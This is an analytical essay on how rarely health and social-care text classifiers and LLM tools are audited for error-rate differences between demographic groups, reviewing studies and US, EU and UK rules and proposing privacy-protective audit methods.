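Few researchers who build text classifiers for health care report how errors differ between groups. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, Bleuze, Fort and colleagues (2026) reviewed 201 articles from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect conditions such as depression from text. Thirteen (6.5%) mentioned that models can be biased, and five (2.5%) raised group fairness. Only some of those five gave separate results for each group.

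Most of the articles (164) discussed bias or clinical usefulness. When they discussed the data, the most common topic was class imbalance (one label being much rarer than the other), which is mainly a problem for accuracy. Three articles mentioned bias already present in the data, and one of them acknowledged that the writer of a medical note may introduce it.

Many of the researchers could not have compared racial groups. Two thirds of the articles (133) used posts from social media or online forums, and only 11 reported race or ethnicity. Only 10 used health records, so the review is weak evidence about software that reads staff notes. Two of the articles with results by sex, race and ethnicity used medical data to predict depression in cancer patients. If both are among the 10, at least a fifth of the record-based studies compared groups, perhaps because hospitals, unlike Reddit, record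 race.

The review by Anadria and colleagues focuses on clinical text. In October 2023, they found 24 fairness studies among 355 papers. This proportion does not show how common fairness tests are, because the search terms included fairness. All 24 studies used data from US hospitals. In most of them, the researchers did not explain why they chose a particular fairness measure, so readers cannot tell whether the measure was chosen before or after the results were seen.

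In their 2026 opinion article, Zhu and colleagues write that tests of overdose-related software on Black and American Indian or Alaska Native patients "remain uncommon", although these groups have especially high overdose death rates. They also want developers to involve people who use drugs, and cite a review in which fewer than 0.2% of studies of AI in health care reported any community involvement. People who use drugs could help an auditor because they may know that "tranq" means xylazine, an animal sedative found in street drugs. A classifier that doesn't recognize the word could miss every patient whose note contains it.

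### Tools already in use

The tools that researchers study are often not the ones that staff use. Bleuze and colleagues know of no system in their review that has reached routine mental health care. More than half of England's local authorities use LLMs to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), but it is unclear which models they use. The choice matters because Gemma's summaries played down women's needs in Rickman's experiment and Llama 3's did not. Residents cannot know which result is more relevant to them unless their council names its model.

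The substance misuse screener at the University of Wisconsin's hospital is a partial exception because its developers published error rates by race, sex and age. But those rates come from patients in Chicago in 2020, and Wisconsin's own trial run was too small to compare groups.

Field and colleagues published error rates by race for child protection models, but only for experimental ones. They did not name the county, so families there cannot know that the figures are about them.

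Operators may already hold some of the data that an audit needs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records from a pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had to sue to obtain them. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the approval rate to 84%, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. If the files include race, calculating this share for each racial group would take little extra work, although a reviewer's decision is not a perfect reference standard.

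### What the rules require

The main rules in the US, the EU and the UK differ in how close they come to requiring an error audit.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require error rates by group? |
|---|---|---|
| US health non-discrimination rule | In force, except for gender identity | No, only "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce risk |
| US certification of health record software | Fairness disclosure ends in late December | No, developers choose the fairness measure |
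| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly, because developers must document accuracy for specific groups |
| UK public sector equality duty | In force | No, but public bodies have to look into possible bias |

### The US health rule

Section 92.210 of the federal health regulations, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), applies to hospitals, clinics and other health programmes that receive money from the US health department. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool.

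Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, calculators, and screening and risk assessment software among the tools the rule covers. But the duty to identify risky tools fits a calculator that asks for the patient's race much better than a classifier that reads notes. A classifier trained on redacted notes has no variable for race, although the notes may still reveal it, so a hospital could argue that it has no duty to identify such a classifier. A patient could reply that words which reveal race are "factors" that measure it, and that the general ban on discrimination applies anyway. On either reading, the hospital can comply without calculating error rates.

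The rule does not protect people on the basis of income, insurance or household type. A related section forbids hospitals from considering a patient's sex when they apply rules about family status. Treating lone mothers worse than lone fathers could violate that section, but treating all lone parents worse than couples would not.

Two recent changes have narrowed the protection. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations that defined sex discrimination to include gender identity (*Tennessee v. Kennedy*). In June 2026, the health department (HHS) announced that it would not enforce those parts but would continue to enforce the rest. Both changes affect gender-expansive patients, the group with the largest difference in stigmatizing language.

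In July 2026, HHS also ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, which prohibit racial discrimination in any programme it funds, including those run by state agencies. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. Notes that describe groups differently can produce unequal error rates without intent, so a gap like the opioid classifier's would not by itself violate the revised regulations. HHS will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent.

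It is unclear how much this weakens section 92.210. The law behind that section takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, but HHS did not mention decision support tools in its announcement. The change may also discourage audits, because a hospital that measures a large gap and does nothing about it could find its conduct harder to defend than a hospital that never measured.

### The end of the fairness label

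A separate US rule came closer to requiring an audit. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies health record software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software with a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool. The list in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) includes the "fairness of intervention in test data". ONC did not specify a fairness measure, so a developer could report similar AUCs for two racial groups and leave out a large difference in false positive rates.

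ONC has removed this requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers will also no longer have to review their risk management practices regularly.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already cover safety and discrimination. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the information to a nutrition label. Some commenters argued that its real readers were the hospital teams who choose and monitor software, not bedside clinicians.

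This seems the stronger argument, because an error rate is most useful to someone deciding whether to buy a tool or where to set its threshold. ONC's point about other federal rules is weak when applied to fairness, since section 92.210 does not require developers to disclose anything to hospitals. Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts. A useful contract would specify the reference standard, the threshold, and the number of true cases and errors in each group, because a contract that mentions only "fairness" lets the vendor choose the measure.

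### The EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Their technical documentation must include the system's accuracy for the specific groups it is meant to be used on. The instructions for users must cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

This is the closest of the four to a stratified error analysis, but accuracy can hide a large gap between groups when a condition is rare. Suppose 2.3% of patients in each of two groups misuse opioids, and a screener wrongly flags 0.6% of the patients who don't. If it misses 13% of cases in the first group and 50% in the second, its accuracy is 99.1% in the first and 98.3% in the second. A developer who reports only those two accuracy figures discloses almost nothing about the missed patients. The Act also does not require developers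 to publish the full technical documentation, so patients may never see it.

High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care, and those that prioritise emergency patients. Software that counts as a medical device can also qualify. The list does not name child protection. Tools that only prepare material for a human assessment, which could include some summarising tools, may be exempt.

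None of the main duties for these systems applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. The EU delayed the duties partly so that companies would first have technical standards to follow. Those standards could specify which error rates developers should report.

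### The UK equality duty

The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires councils, hospitals and other public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, but not social class. The Act does not mention error rates.

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never tried to find out, through testing or an independent check, whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not release the force from its duty. The judges did not find that the software was biased.

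The same reasoning should apply to a council that summarises care records with an LLM, so relying on a vendor's assurance that the model is fair would be risky. The ruling does not prescribe a test, and for a summarising tool a swap test on the council's own records might be enough. For a classifier that flags families, a council probably could not look into bias properly without comparing error rates between groups.

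### Privacy and the need for group data

An auditor cannot compare error rates by race without knowing people's race, which is among the most sensitive facts in a record. Anadria and colleagues call for datasets to include more of this sensitive information to help developers build accurate and safe tools, but they note that hospitals often want to remove it before sharing data with researchers.

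Families under investigation may reasonably fear that a caseworker will use their race against them or that the agency will pass the information on. Zhu and colleagues warn that research with people who use drugs can lead to stigma and surveillance. In opposing disparate-impact liability, HHS objects on principle to pressure on hospitals and agencies to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". That objection is stronger against separate thresholds for each group, which use race to decide what happens to the next patient, than against an audit, which uses race to count past errors.

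Withholding race from researchers protects patients less than it seems to, because redacted notes still contain many clues to it. But adding race to a file does increase the risk if the file leaks, because recorded race is usually correct, whereas models often predict an individual's race incorrectly.

Sharing notes may also put some groups at more risk than others. Anadria and colleagues cite research in which software that removes identifying details worked less well for some groups. For example, if an agency anonymised its notes with one of the name-finding tools that Field and colleagues tested, the tool would leave Black families' names in the notes more often.

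Anadria and colleagues suggest synthetic records as a possible solution. These avoid exposing real people, but they are a poor substitute for real records in an audit of documentation, because a program that imitates existing notes cannot supply the facts that staff left out.

The EU's 2024 AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process data on race or health to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not work and they deleted the sensitive data afterwards. The 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for bias detection, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). UK data protection law also allows organisations to use data on race to monitor equality of treatment, as long as they do not use it to make decisions about particular individuals.

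An agency can reduce the risk by keeping race data separate from the case notes. One team could send record numbers, flags and true outcomes to a separate office that holds the race data, and that office would return only the counts for each group. The auditor would never see a named person's race beside the text of their file. Auditors would need closer access to read the notes behind the errors, but only for a small sample.

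A table of counts can identify people when the numbers are small, so a hospital might withhold every count below 10. If its classifier misses 20% of cases, the hospital would then withhold the number of missed patients for any group with fewer than about 50 true cases, and these are the groups about which least is known. The hospital could give the full table to a regulator or an independent auditor under a duty of confidentiality, and combine several years of figures for publication once the counts are large enough.
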